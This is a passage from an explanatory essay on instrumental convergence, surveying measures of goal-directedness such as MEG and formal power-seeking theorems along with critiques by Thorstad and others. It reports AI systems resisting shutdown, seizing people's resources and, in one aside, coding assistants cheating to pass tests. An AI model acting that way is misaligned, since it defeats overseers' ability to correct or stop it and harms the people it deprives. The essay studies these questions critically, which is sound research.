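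MIRI expects more systems like this partly because goal-oriented behaviour is economically useful and AI companies are trying to produce it. Its deeper reason is that solving problems over a long time horizon is "essentially the same thing as goal-oriented behavior". The world is large and plans keep going wrong, so a system that finishes long tasks must be good at foreseeing and getting round obstacles, and must be disposed to keep going. MIRI infers that a superintelligent system with this disposition would treat people who interfere with its work, and attempts to shut it down or change its goals, as further obstacles.

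This definition avoids the triviality problem, because a stone does not find a new route when someone blocks the old one. Stockfish meets the definition, but like any ordinary chess engine, it will never defend its computer's power supply. Goal-oriented behaviour is therefore not enough for instrumental convergence.

The 2025 online reply *MIRI's "The Problem" hinges on diagnostic dilution* finds a gap at the same point. It begins with a deliberately silly inference about how many children someone you are about to meet has. The number is a non-negative 32-bit integer, and almost all of those are above a million, so they probably have more than a million children. The inference goes wrong by replacing what you know, that this is a count of children, with something much vaguer that follows from it.

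According to the reply, MIRI makes the same mistake about capable AI. Its example is an AI that builds football stadiums without human help. The AI has to deal with unreliable suppliers, negotiate with planners, and decide against an amazing statue out front if the statue would leave the stadium unfinished. All of this is goal-directed behaviour, but nothing in the job requires the AI to eliminate everyone who might threaten the project. We reach that conclusion only if we forget about the stadium and ask what goal-directed agents do in general.

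In the discussion, readers who defended MIRI argued that people already know how to build and check stadiums, so developers could assemble the AI from well-tested parts or train it in a simulation. They might not have those options for a task beyond human ability. These readers added that a stadium gets finished, while a system that had to maximise a stadium's income for ever would have much more use for money and influence.

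One commenter also put the disagreement into a formula. Let G be the systems that act instrumentally in the way the thesis describes, let L be the ones that carry out long, complex tasks, and assume that all of L falls within G. Then P(L | G) ≤ P(harmless | G) / P(harmless | L). If only 5% of G are harmless but half of L are, then L can make up at most a tenth of G. The commenter doubted that L was such a small part of G, because systems that carry out long tasks seem like the standard example of G. The author answered that G is a vague, imaginary population, and that any particular list of useful tasks would cover only a tiny part of it. The two sides disagree about which systems to count, much as Turner and Bensinger disagree about what "most plans" means.

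The author seems right that MIRI's argument needs another premise, and suggests two candidates. One is that the system will have to work while under attack, for instance from hackers or a hostile state. The other is that a clever system with some features of goal-directedness will acquire the rest through generalisation. The author doubts this second premise, partly from experience with AI coding assistants. These assistants try hard to write code that passes its tests, and sometimes cheat to do it, but the author had never seen one talk a user into an easier specification, which would serve the same apparent goal. This is one person's experience with the models of 2025, but it shows that it would help to test whether a system pursues an outcome by means that its training did not directly reward.

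### The intentional stance

Attempts to decide when a goal explains behaviour usually start from the work of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we are justified in ascribing beliefs and goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it. We can predict a chess computer's next move from the physics of its circuits or from its program, but it is far easier to assume that it is trying to win and look for a good move. Dennett called this last approach the *intentional stance*.

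The stance offers a way around the triviality problem. We can write down a utility function for the randomly twitching robot only after it has twitched, so the function never helps us predict the next twitch. But a short description like "it is after the cheese" lets us predict where a mouse will go when we move the cheese. This usefulness comes in degrees, so it might be measurable.

### Measuring how well a goal predicts

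In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) propose a measure called *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG). Their running example is a mouse in the middle of a small grid, with cheese equally likely to be on the left or the right. The mouse sees where the cheese is, moves left or right, and either gets the cheese or doesn't.

The calculation starts from a guess about the goal, such as a utility of +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The next step is to work out how something with that goal would behave. A perfect mouse always gets the cheese, but the measure should also recognise clumsy ones. So for each level of success that is possible, the method finds the policy that reaches that level and is otherwise as random as possible. Randomness here means *entropy*, the standard measure of how unpredictable a choice is. Choosing the most random policy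 avoids building in assumptions that the goal does not justify. The last step is to find which of these policies best predicts the real mouse, and to compare its predictions with blind guessing. In symbols:

MEG(π, U) = max over π′ of E[ Σ ( log π′(D | Pa) − log(1/n) ) ]

Here π is the system's actual policy, U is the supposed utility function, and π′ ranges over the maximum-entropy policies for U. D is a decision, Pa is the information it depends on, and n is the number of options. The sum runs over all decisions, E is the average over what the system actually does, and the logarithms are natural.

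For a single decision, a maximum-entropy policy chooses each option with probability proportional to exp(β × its expected utility), where β is a *rationality parameter*. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows it approaches optimal. The mouse therefore goes towards the cheese with probability e^β / (e^β + e^−β).

Suppose the real mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time. The best match is β = log 2, since 2 / (2 + ½) = 0.8. The average log probability assigned to the mouse's actual choice is then 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or about −0.50. Guessing at random gives log ½, or about −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese is perfectly predictable at β = ∞, so its score is 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69. A mouse that moves at random scores 0.

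MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one. Ten runs of the perfect mouse are about a thousand times as likely under a cheese-seeking policy as under a random one. For ten typical runs of the 80% mouse, the ratio is only about seven.

MacDermott and colleagues prove that the score lies between 0 and the sum of log n over all the decisions, where n is the number of options at each decision. A system that chooses at random has the minimum score, and one that follows the only optimal policy has the maximum. The maximum rises with the number of decisions and options, because a longer or more complicated task gives more chances to see evidence of goal-directedness, so scores from tasks of different sizes are hard to compare. Changing the units of the utility function does not affect the score, because doubling every utility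 halves the best-fitting β. If β were fixed at 1, a perfect mouse would seem more goal-directed with utilities of +2 and −2 than with +1 and −1.

If the target is the right temperature, a thermostat that always heats a cold room and never heats a warm one scores 0.69 per decision, the same as the perfect mouse. The formula has no term for foresight or for whether the system has a model of itself. A system can therefore score high while lacking most of the features that the argument for instrumental convergence requires, and someone who accepts the measure can count thermostats as goal-directed without expecting them to defend themselves.

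### When the goal is unknown

Often an observer has no particular utility function in mind. The method then takes a set of target variables, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese, and finds the highest score for any utility function of those variables. For the cheese, there are effectively only three functions to try: getting it has higher utility, missing it does, or the two are equal.

The measure avoids the triviality problem when its targets are out in the world, because a policy then doesn't get the maximum score just for being deterministic. If the targets include the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, for the same reason that the corridor robot maximises the utility of going right. MacDermott and colleagues note that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs would not be very insightful.

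One of their theorems is relevant to instrumental goals. If a system's decisions affect a target only through an intermediate variable, the system will appear at least as goal-directed towards that variable as towards the target. The proof takes any utility function for the target and gives each value of the intermediate variable the average utility that follows from it. Every policy has the same expected utility under both functions, so every maximum-entropy policy for the target is also one for the intermediate variable. The best prediction of the system's behaviour from the intermediate variable's policies is therefore at least as good as the best from the target's.

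A mouse always goes through the left of two doors that lead to the same cheese. It scores 0 for pursuing the cheese, because it gets the cheese whatever it does, and 0.69 for pursuing the left door.

MacDermott and colleagues call these intermediate targets *pseudo-terminal goals*. An agent that steers towards an outcome next week must also appear to steer towards some state of affairs tomorrow, so an observer can find evidence of goals without waiting a week. But the observer cannot tell from this behaviour whether the system pursues the intermediate outcome for its own sake. The agents that hoarded surplus keys in Keys and Chests raised the same difficulty.

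The theorem requires the intermediate variable to carry all of the influence that a system's decisions have on the final outcome, so it does not imply that a goal-directed system will look directed at power or at staying on. In the depot, the robot's morning decisions affect the final delivery count through both the number of boxes delivered by noon and whether the robot is still on afterwards. If its afternoon routine is fixed, the theorem applies to these two variables together. The robot might trade one for the other, so it need not look directed at staying on when that variable is considered separately.

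### CliffWorld

For longer tasks, the method starts with a guess for β, works out the corresponding policy, and compares that policy's utility with the real system's. It raises β if the real system does better and lowers it if the system does worse. This always leads to the best β because there is only one maximum. When the goal is unknown, the method adjusts the utility function at the same time. That search can get stuck at a local maximum, so its result is only a lower bound on the true score.

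MacDermott and colleagues tested both versions in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, but a cliff runs along the top row between them. Wind pushes the agent an extra square upwards 30% of the time. The reward is +10 in the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 elsewhere. For the version with an unknown goal, a small neural network represented the utility of each square.

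The first experiment varied how often the agent made a random move instead of its best one. When 10% of moves were random, the score was 2.4 for the true reward and 26.1 for the best utility function that the search found. At 50% the scores were 0.20 and 2.9, and from 70% upwards they were close to zero. One would expect the scores to fall as the policy becomes more random.

The second experiment used policies that were optimal, but made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to four.

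| Squares in the goal | Score for the true reward | Score with the goal unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

More policies succeed when the goal is larger, so success is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it. This is why scores in the middle column generally fall, although they rise slightly between three squares and four. The right-hand column stays high because the optimal policy always heads for the nearest goal squares. A utility function that values only those squares predicts the agent's path better than the true reward does, so the method attributes to the agent a narrower goal than the one that defined its task.

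Two of the results are reasons for caution about the method. With a one-square goal, the search over utility functions scored 34.3, less than the 37.8 for the true reward. A complete search that included the true reward would have scored at least 37.8, so this one probably missed the best function, even in a world of only forty squares. The optimal policy's 37.8 is also about sixteen times the 2.4 for a policy with 10% random moves. Near a cliff, an occasional random move can lose a lot of reward, and the method then seems to score an agent that clearly pursues the reward but sometimes slips as if it hardly cared about the reward.

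MacDermott and colleagues list further limits of MEG. An observer has to be able to run different policies in the environment, so recordings of past behaviour are not enough. The calculation may be intractable in large environments. The score may also be misleadingly low if a system pursues something that nobody thought to include among the targets, so a low score does not show that a system has no goals. They therefore describe MEG as a measure of evidence.

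The score also depends on the situations the system encounters. Two policies that differ only in their first move may end up in different parts of the world and get very different scores. The measure cannot distinguish between goals that always coincided during observation, such as getting the coin and going right in the CoinRun training levels. MacDermott and colleagues think that inspecting a network's internal workings might eventually distinguish such goals better.

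### Changing the circumstances

MEG does not distinguish pursuing a goal from avoiding it. A mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, the same as one that reaches it 80% of the time, because both behaviours are equally unlikely to be accidental. The paper mentions the option of making the score negative whenever a system does worse than chance.

The depot example shows that the fix does not always help. Suppose the caretaker is due at noon and the robot can either lock the cover or spend the whole morning delivering. Take "still on at 1 p.m." as the target. A planner whose model includes the visit locks the cover and scores 0.69. A planner whose model omits the visit keeps delivering and also scores 0.69, because it does as badly as possible at staying on. With the fix, the second planner scores −0.69, as if it were trying to get itself switched off, although its plans don't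 take the switch into account at all. The observer has to change the circumstances to discover this. If the caretaker cancels the visit, the first planner goes back to delivering when it receives the news, while the second carries on as before.

*Discovering Agents* (2023), by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, uses a test of this kind to define an agent as a system that adapts its behaviour when someone changes how its environment works. For the mouse, one could change how likely the cheese is to be on each side, or what happens when the mouse moves, and see whether its policy changes to match. This can distinguish between goals that coincided before the change, which is the main advantage MacDermott and colleagues concede to the test.

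MacDermott and colleagues, two of whom worked on both papers, also have several criticisms of the test in *Discovering Agents*. It gives only a yes or no answer, and it assumes that some variables in the model already represent the agent's utilities. It also requires the observer to label some variables as "mechanisms", the rules by which other variables behave, without defining what makes a variable a mechanism. MacDermott and colleagues describe the mouse with and without these labels, in essentially the same causal model, and the test detects an agent only in the version with them.

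*Agents and Devices* (2018), an older proposal by Laurent Orseau and colleagues, estimates the probability that a system is an agent with a goal and not "just a device", given what it has done. According to MacDermott and colleagues, the method assumes that an agent usually takes the best action for its goal and occasionally acts at random, then infers which goals would fit. It handles the triviality problem by giving more initial weight to utility functions that a short computer program can express. A function that exactly matches a long series of random twitches needs a long program, so it starts with almost no weight. MEG does not penalise complexity and relies instead on the choice of targets.

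### Is there a fact of the matter?

All these methods require the observer to make choices. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score measures how well a formal model fits a system, not an underlying property of the system.

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that the definition is too permissive, because it makes any agent goal-directed towards anything outside its influence. They begin with three variations on the mouse example. In the first, there is no cheese, so every policy is equally good, and wandering at random is indistinguishable from looking for cheese. In the second, a stone replaces the mouse and cannot move. In the third, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes.

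MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system's MEG for a utility function is 0 if its decisions have no causal influence on that function. All policies then earn the same utility, so the most random of them is blind guessing, and MEG measures improvement over blind guessing. The theorem applies to the missing cheese example. The stone also scores 0, because MEG is at most the log of the number of options, and the stone has only one.

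Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the theorem may handle the stone, but think the black hole case depends on how it is formalised. If a model includes arrows from the mouse's move to its position and from its position to its utility, the theorem as stated does not apply. Its proof still works, though, because it requires only that every policy has the same expected utility. The mouse ends up in the black hole whichever way it goes, so it also scores 0. The measure does not classify any of these systems as goal-directed.

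Rajcic and Søgaard answer this in a footnote. They write that when 0 is the highest score any behaviour could get, a score of 0 does not mean that the mouse lacks the goal, only that its MEG is 0. That is true, and it fits with treating the score as evidence. To learn whether a mouse likes cheese, we have to test it in a grid that contains some. Rajcic and Søgaard also mention a proposal by Tom Everitt and colleagues that estimates what a system is capable of and compares its behaviour with the best it could do given those abilities. This would help to distinguish a system that lacks a goal from one that has it but can't reach it.

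Their objection about granularity is harder to answer. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and it might not come if it could only eat the cheese tomorrow. We can add a condition to any goal we attribute to it and get a slightly different goal, just as winning a tennis match differs from winning it by a certain margin. We can test some of these distinctions by swapping the cheese for another piece and watching what the mouse does. But there is always another distinction to test, and the observer has to decide which ones matter. A simple version of the same problem arose in CliffWorld, where the measure ranked "the nearest goal squares" above "the goal squares".

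Whether a robot's goal is to deliver boxes or medicine to a clinic matters little for instrumental convergence. The goal's limits on quantity and time matter a great deal, but a single afternoon's deliveries might look the same whether the robot is aiming to deliver five boxes that day or as many as possible forever.

Rajcic and Søgaard also object that the models behind MEG contain one agent in an environment that does not respond to it strategically. They imagine two mice that can each smell the cheese and watch what the other does. If one moves away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether the first is bluffing or just has a poor sense of smell, and the answer depends on what the first mouse expects the second to think. A diagram of these influences contains a loop, which the standard models do not allow. Game theory can handle such loops, but the amount of computation grows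 exponentially with the number of possible decisions, and the modeller must first decide whether the mice are cooperating or competing.

This is a serious practical problem for measuring AI systems that deal with people and with each other. It is weaker support for the claim about objectivity, because a quantity can be definite and still be impractical to compute. An observer could also hold the second mouse's policy fixed and measure the first mouse's score against it. The result would be well defined, though it might not hold once the second mouse adapted.

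Rajcic and Søgaard's central philosophical argument is that Dennett's view of goals is incompatible with measuring them objectively. If ascribing a goal is just a useful way of predicting a system, then several different ascriptions can be equally good in different contexts, and none of them identifies the goal the system really has. They think that people who start from Dennett and then treat a score as a discovery about the system are tacitly reintroducing real inner goals.

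MEG depends on the observer's choices, as MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge, but two observers who agree on the variables, the environment and the policy will get the same score. MEG has no general rule for converting a score from one set of variables to another. A claim that a system is highly goal-directed is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the targets and the situations.

Rajcic and Søgaard accept such measures as one tool among others, as long as people who use them state their assumptions. They propose putting AI systems into realistic simulations with other agents and watching how the systems behave under different constraints. An observer could look for persistence or sensitivity to norms without first deciding what goal the system has. They draw on research that found brain activity in mice that tracks progress through a task, so an animal may not need to represent the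 goal itself to reach it. They acknowledge one convincing argument against simulations, which is that the ways people use AI agents keep changing, so a simulation of current uses may reveal little about future ones.

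## Proofs about agents that act optimally

Mathematicians who write proofs about instrumental convergence specify the agent's goal themselves, so they don't have to detect one. They usually describe a simple world and an agent that scores its outcomes, assume the agent always finds the best course of action, and work out what the best courses have in common across many ways of scoring. If the proof is correct, its conclusion is certain for agents of that kind. The remaining questions are whether real systems resemble those agents and how much of Omohundro's and Bostrom's thesis the conclusion covers.

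### Regions and resources

Benson-Tilsen and Soares gave one of the earliest proofs. In their model, the universe consists of a finite number of regions, each in some state. At every time step the agent chooses an action for each region, and the region's next state depends only on that action and its present state. The agent also has a stock of resources to divide among the regions. Some actions need resources, some use them up and some produce more, and whatever the agent doesn't spend carries over to the next step. Regions affect each other only through this stock.

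The agent assigns a utility to the final state of each region and adds up these utilities. It is *indifferent* to a region if every state of that region has the same utility. The theorems are about what Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a *cheap lunch*, a way of acting in a region that gives back all the resources it uses and at some point produces new ones. They have in mind things like solar panels, which eventually generate at least as much energy as it took to make them. Suppose a region has a cheap lunch that doesn't compete for resources with the agent's plans elsewhere.

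- If the agent is indifferent to the region, at least one of its optimal strategies extracts resources there.
- If those resources would also let it do better elsewhere than it could without them, all of its optimal strategies extract resources there.
- If it does care about the region, the same is true as long as the gain elsewhere exceeds the most that the region's state could matter to it.

The short proofs start with any strategy that extracts nothing from the region, then modify it by adding the cheap lunch and using the resulting resources elsewhere. If this increases total utility, the original strategy was not optimal.

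Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the theorems with a "Bit Universe", in which each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1 to gain one unit of energy, which permanently replaces the bit with an X. It can also spend one unit of energy to flip a bit. Its utility is the number of 1s at the end, weighted by region.

Suppose there are two regions of three bits each. People live in one, which starts as 101 and has weight w. The other starts as 000 and has weight 1. If the agent leaves the people's region alone, its highest possible total is 1 + 2w, which it gets by burning one 0 in the other region to turn another into a 1. It can always get a higher total by changing the people's region.

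| Weight w | People's region at the end | Other region at the end | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below ½ | XXX | 111 | 3 |
| Between ½ and 1 | 1X1 | 11X | 2 + 2w |
| Above 1 | 111 | 1XX | 1 + 3w |

The agent either takes the people's resources or rearranges their region to suit its own values, whatever the weight. Benson-Tilsen and Soares doubt that people would be satisfied with the result, because human preferences are complicated and the agent's are independent of them.

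This last step is not part of the proof. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, points out that the designers choose the weights and would presumably give the human region a large one, so resources would flow into it, as in the bottom row of the table. Thorstad also finds the theorems unsurprising, because an agent that cares nothing for us won't treat us well. Benson-Tilsen and Soares more or less agree, saying the theorems will seem trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious.

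Even so, the model is useful for testing replies to Omohundro. Some people have suggested that a powerful AI would ignore the Earth because there is far more energy in space, which holds in the model only if taking from the Earth uses up more resources than it yields or the extra resources are no use to the agent. Otherwise, the agent uses both sources. Others have suggested that AI systems would prefer to trade with us, which holds only while trading brings in more than the agent could get by force.

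The model is less suited to studying self-preservation, because the agent is outside its world and nothing in the regions can switch it off. One could add a region whose state determines whether the agent can still act, but Benson-Tilsen and Soares regard this kind of fix as somewhat ad hoc. Their agent can also always find the best strategy. They expect a weaker agent to strip a region of resources too if it can work out how, but they have no theorem about when it would.

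### Options as lists of visits

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) did not use a separate notion of resources in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They studied finite Markov decision processes without a specified reward function and asked which actions are optimal for most possible reward functions.

Suppose a robot can either shut down permanently or enter a room from which it can go to any of three places, A, B or C, and stay there. Its reward depends only on which state it is in.

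The *visit distribution* of a policy is a list with one entry for each state, giving the number of times the robot will be there, with later visits discounted. In symbols, it is f = Σ γᵗ E[e(sₜ)], where sₜ is the state at time t and e(s) is a list with a 1 in the place for s and 0 everywhere else. With γ = 0.9, two of the robot's four policies look like this:

| Policy | Start | Off | Room | A | B | C |
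|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down | 1 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Go to the room, then A | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 8.1 | 0 | 0 |

Multiplying each entry in a policy's list by the reward for that state and adding the results gives the policy's value. Two policies with the same list therefore have the same value whatever the rewards are, so the set of lists available from a state describes all of the agent's options there. The agent has one available list in the off state and three in the room.

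Some options can never be better than all the others. For example, if a robot can stay in either of two places, alternating between them is never better than staying in the one that gives more reward. Turner and colleagues call such options *dominated* and can mostly ignore them.

### Power as average success

Philosophers often understand power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Turner and colleagues turn this into a formula:

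Power(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here R is a reward function, and V* is the total discounted reward that an optimal policy for R earns starting from state s. E is the average over reward functions drawn from some distribution. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for being in s now, because the agent can no longer change it. The factor (1 − γ)/γ keeps the result bounded as γ approaches 1.

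Suppose the reward for each state is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. Once off, the robot stays off, so its power in that state is the average reward for one state, ½. From the room, it can choose the best of three places, whose reward averages ¾. In general, the best of n rewards averages n/(n + 1).

The measure also depends on how good the options are. Suppose a robot can stay where it is or step into a second place, from which it must step straight back. With γ near 1, its power is about 0.58. If it could also stay in the second place, its power would be about 0.67.

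When γ is near 1, almost all the reward comes from the state where the robot ends up. There are four such states, each equally likely to be the best, so the room is optimal with probability ¾. For smaller γ, the rewards on the way matter more, and the probability is ½ + γ/4. A robot that counts only the next step's reward has no reason to favour the room, because the room and the off state are equally likely to give a high reward. This is the formal counterpart of the delivery planner that left the switch uncovered because its horizon was short.

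### What "most" means

All these figures depend on the uniform distribution. If we know the robot gets a reward of 1 for being off and nothing for anything else, the off state has a power of 1 and the room has a power of 0. It seems we could get any answer by choosing the right distribution.

To avoid this, Turner and colleagues count the *permutations* of a reward function, which are the ways of rearranging its rewards among the states. For example, suppose off, A, B and C have four different rewards, and γ is so close to 1 that the start and the room hardly matter. There are 24 ways to assign the four rewards. The highest reward falls on the off state in 6 of them and on A, B or C in the other 18. These counts are the same whatever the four rewards are, even if someone chose the original assignment to make shutdown best.

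Turner and colleagues define "most" by comparing permutations of a distribution. State A has at least as much power as state B "for most" distributions if, for every distribution, at least as many of its permutations give A more power as give B more power, ignoring ties. This is weaker than the usual sense of "most", since an even split is enough. They also give a condition under which the result doesn't hold with A and B swapped, but they leave open how large the majority is in general.

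Comparing two states also requires a way to say that one has more options. The options from state s *contain a copy* of the options from state s′ if one can swap pairs of states so that every option from s′ turns into an option from s. The two main theorems are then:

- **States with more options have more power.** If the options from s contain a copy of the undominated options from s′, then s has at least as much power as s′ for most distributions, at every discount rate.
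- **Keeping options open tends to be optimal.** Suppose two actions lead into separate parts of the world, and the agent can reach those parts only by taking them. If the options after one action contain a copy of the options after the other, the action with more options is optimal at least as often for most distributions, again at every discount rate. It also tends to lead to more power.

The proofs match each reward function that makes the action with fewer options strictly better to one that favors the action with more options. Swapping states in the first reward function gives the second, under which the action with more options can do everything that made the other action better before. The swap never turns two different reward functions into the same one, so those that favor the action with fewer options can't be in the majority.

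The condition is strict enough that neither theorem applies as stated to the robot example when γ is below 1, because the robot passes through the room before it gets to A, while shutdown is immediate. If shutting down also took a step, so that the robot first walked into a cupboard and then turned off, both theorems would apply at every discount rate. This is because swapping the cupboard with the room, and the off state with A, turns "cupboard, then off" into "room, then A".

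Turner and colleagues acknowledge that such symmetries are hard to find, so they prove another result for agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited future, which corresponds to γ = 1. Only the long run matters to such an agent, so the cupboard makes no difference. Its optimal policies tend to end up in larger sets of long-run outcomes. In particular, they tend not to end up in any one resting place when others are available. A robot might still pass through a resting place that it can leave, such as the middle of a room. It can't leave the off state, so to end up elsewhere it must never be shut down.

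"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" uses the example of Pac-Man with the usual scoring removed. At one point, going left takes the player into a ghost, which ends the game, while the other directions leave thousands of long-run outcomes possible. Most reward functions therefore make it optimal not to go left, although most of them are nothing like the normal score.

Outside such clear cases, the theorems often yield no prediction. Tarsney observes that in many situations no notion of power that could be a convergent goal will rank the agent's options, so the thesis doesn't help us predict what the agent will do.

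It is also not true by definition that optimal agents seek power. Turner and colleagues prove this with a counterexample, and the following layout gives the same figures. A robot can go to a landing, where it can either stay for good or continue to a junction. It can also go directly to the junction, which leads to two places where it can stay. With γ near 1 and independent uniform rewards, the landing has a power of ¾ because it gives access to three resting places, and the junction has a power of ⅔ because it gives access to two. But going to the landing is optimal only if it is the best of the three resting places, which has a probability of ⅓, so for most reward functions the optimal robot goes directly to the junction, where it has less power.

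Power in this sense can also be benign. Turner and colleagues suggest that a robot crossing a room with a vase in it will tend not to break the vase right away, because breaking it would reduce the robot's options.

### From shutdown to catastrophe

Turner and colleagues conclude that agents maximising average reward would generally stop us from deactivating them if they could. They also conjecture that, with γ near 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. They say they don't yet formally understand when seeking power takes it away from others, and have not proved that superintelligent AI would seek power.

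Thorstad raises three objections to using the theorems to argue that AI will disempower humanity. One is *premise shifting*. The argument needs the claim that agents are likely to pursue their goals to a catastrophic degree, but the theorems are about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. Resistance to shutdown would help to explain why we couldn't stop a system that was already trying to disempower us, but it does little to show that a system would try.

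Seeking "power" in the technical sense doesn't necessarily mean disempowering people. An agent has power if it is well placed to achieve its goals, which could be to benefit humanity, save the whales or drink green tea. Thorstad also cites Gallow's argument that disempowering people might leave an agent with fewer options, because it would have fewer others to interact with.

This objection seems correct, and the authors concede much of it in their caveats. But it applies to an argument about catastrophe. Staying in operation has been on the list of convergent goals from the start, so a theorem about avoiding shutdown still supports part of the original thesis.

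### Dreamland

Thorstad also objects that we could easily remove the threat. Designers could replace the single off state with *Dreamland*, a large network of harmless states. The agent could move freely between these states but never leave Dreamland, and in each state it would do something like counting sheep.

If Dreamland has ten states and the room keeps its three places, the robot could end up in any of thirteen places, all with independent uniform rewards. With γ near 1, the room is optimal with probability 3/13, or about 23%, down from 75%. Entering Dreamland gives the robot a power of 10/11, compared with ¾ for the room. The robot will now probably put itself to sleep, by the same reasoning that implied it would avoid shutdown.

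Thorstad presents this as a dilemma. A defender can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then telling them about Dreamland is a simple fix for the danger. Or the defender can say that a sophisticated agent would notice the dreams are all much the same and value them alike. Thorstad has some sympathy with this answer, but accepting it means giving up the counting argument, because if we can't count the dreams separately, it is unclear why we should count the states outside Dreamland separately.

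In the example, if all ten dreams share one random reward, Dreamland counts as a single place again, and the probability that the room is optimal rises from 23% to 75%. The physical set-up is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from our assumption about which states could have different values.

There is a reasonable reply, but it depends on assumptions about which goals designers are likely to choose, because counting states isn't enough. The delivery planner's goal was to deliver boxes, letters or food. Every dream leaves the goods at the depot, so for any of these goals the dreams are equally worthless. If people build systems to get things done in the outside world, they will probably give them mostly goals like these. The simple fix also looks less attractive, because a robot that retires to Dreamland delivers nothing. Its designers would have to train it to prefer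 working, and could no longer rely on the count that made Dreamland appealing.

### Goals an agent might have had

Thorstad's deepest objection is that permutations are *motivationally inert*. Suppose the robot assigns a value of 3 to being off, 2 to A, and 1 each to B and C. It will shut itself down. Nine of the twelve ways to arrange these four numbers favour the room, but the robot acts only on the values it has. If it is uncertain about its reward, as Thorstad notes in the longer paper, it has already taken that uncertainty into account when choosing.

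The count might still be informative if the robot could easily have had one of the other arrangements. Thorstad thinks the argument should be read this way, but denies that such alternatives are always easy to arrive at. Suppose someone can help an old lady across the street or rob her, and values these at 1 and −100. Swapping the numbers describes a person who thinks robbery is mildly good and helping is terrible. It isn't just luck that most of us are not like that. Adding blackmail at −150 and murder at −500 gives 24 arrangements, 18 of which favour a crime, but barely makes a crime more likely. Thorstad expects something similar of capable AI systems. Their training would be far from perfect, but could still make the worst rearrangements unlikely.

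Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this. They note that some permutations may be more likely than others, and that AI designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They answer that it might still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. In an informal account of the work, Turner argues by analogy that if you had good reason to think typing random strings usually blows up your computer, you wouldn't feel safe typing your thesis just because it isn't random. You would first want to understand what causes the explosions.

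That seems a fair argument for caution, but it doesn't give us a probability. A commenter on the theorems describes a game of up to a million turns in which an agent can stop at any time, and each possible reward function rewards stopping at only one turn. When the agent reaches turn 436, almost all the reward functions that could still reward it require it to carry on. Yet if we want an agent that stops at turn 436, we can simply reward it for stopping there, however many other reward functions would have it continue.

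Experiments on learned goals also suggest that permutations of the reward are the wrong set of alternatives. The CoinRun agents learned a goal that had coincided with the intended one in training, not a random rearrangement of the reward. This supports Thorstad's point that goals come from training rather than from random assignment over states, but it is less reassuring about how often training will produce the intended goal. Estimating the risk of shutdown avoidance would require knowing which mistaken goals training tends to produce and how many of those favour staying on. The theorems could help only with the second question.

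### Is optimal behaviour the right thing to study?

All of these results assume that the agent finds an optimal policy. In an online exchange, another AI safety researcher told Turner that this assumption makes the results misleading about real agents. The best possible arrangement of human neurons for reproductive fitness would probably have us born knowing enormous amounts, but knowing this doesn't help us predict what people do. We can also know almost nothing about the optimal policy for the computer game StarCraft and still make useful claims about the programs that play it.

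Turner replied at the time that optimal agents are a simplified first case, and that theorists can add realistic complications once they understand it. Turner also pointed out that some training methods provably converge on an optimal policy. The critic answered that those proofs mostly don't cover the neural networks people actually use. The critic also argued that optimality is not an ordinary simplification, because a perfect policy in a complicated world amounts to a complete cheat sheet rather than skill at a task, though the two can look alike in very simple cases.

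Turner and colleagues had noticed a version of this problem. Some policy would have you pick the winning lottery ticket, so their formula implies that you have the power to win the lottery. An appendix therefore defines power relative to the policies an agent actually knows how to find. Its example has five end states, two of which are hidden, meaning that an agent can reach each one only by choosing a single action from an astronomically large number. With independent uniform rewards and γ = 1, an agent that moves at random has a power of ½. An agent that can find the three easy end states has a power of ¾, and one that could find all five would have a power of ⅚. At an early fork, one branch leads to two of the easy states, and the other leads to the third easy state and both hidden ones. The standard definition gives more power to the second branch, but under the revised definition, an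 agent that can't find the hidden states has more power on the first. The main theorems, however, use the standard definition.

Thorstad makes a related complaint, which the longer paper calls the *wise fool* problem. The argument requires an agent clever enough to overpower humanity, but represents it with a kind of model that psychologists consider inadequate for human thought. Such a model cannot represent an agent that weighs reasons for and against being shut down.

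Turner later wrote, in a note added to the exchange, that the critic had been right that it was misguided to think about optimal policies at all, and that failing to listen was a serious mistake that had made the work much less useful. Turner also now thinks the original work was wrong to treat a reward function as a description of the agent's goal.

This does not affect the proofs, and Turner still defends one way of reading them. On this reading, the proofs are about the internal goals of an agent that scores outcomes in its model of the world and plans to bring about the ones that score highest. The states are the outcomes the agent distinguishes in its model, the numbers are its utilities, and the permutations are other goals it might have had. The delivery planner fits this description well, but a thermostat doesn't, and neither does a network that has learned a good habit without representing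 its consequences.

On this reading, the theorems depend on several of the same features as the informal argument, such as a model in which the agent can be switched off. They also don't answer Thorstad's question about permutations, because that still requires an account of which internal goals training is likely to produce. The assumption of perfect optimality was easier to remove. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the results to many other ways of making decisions.

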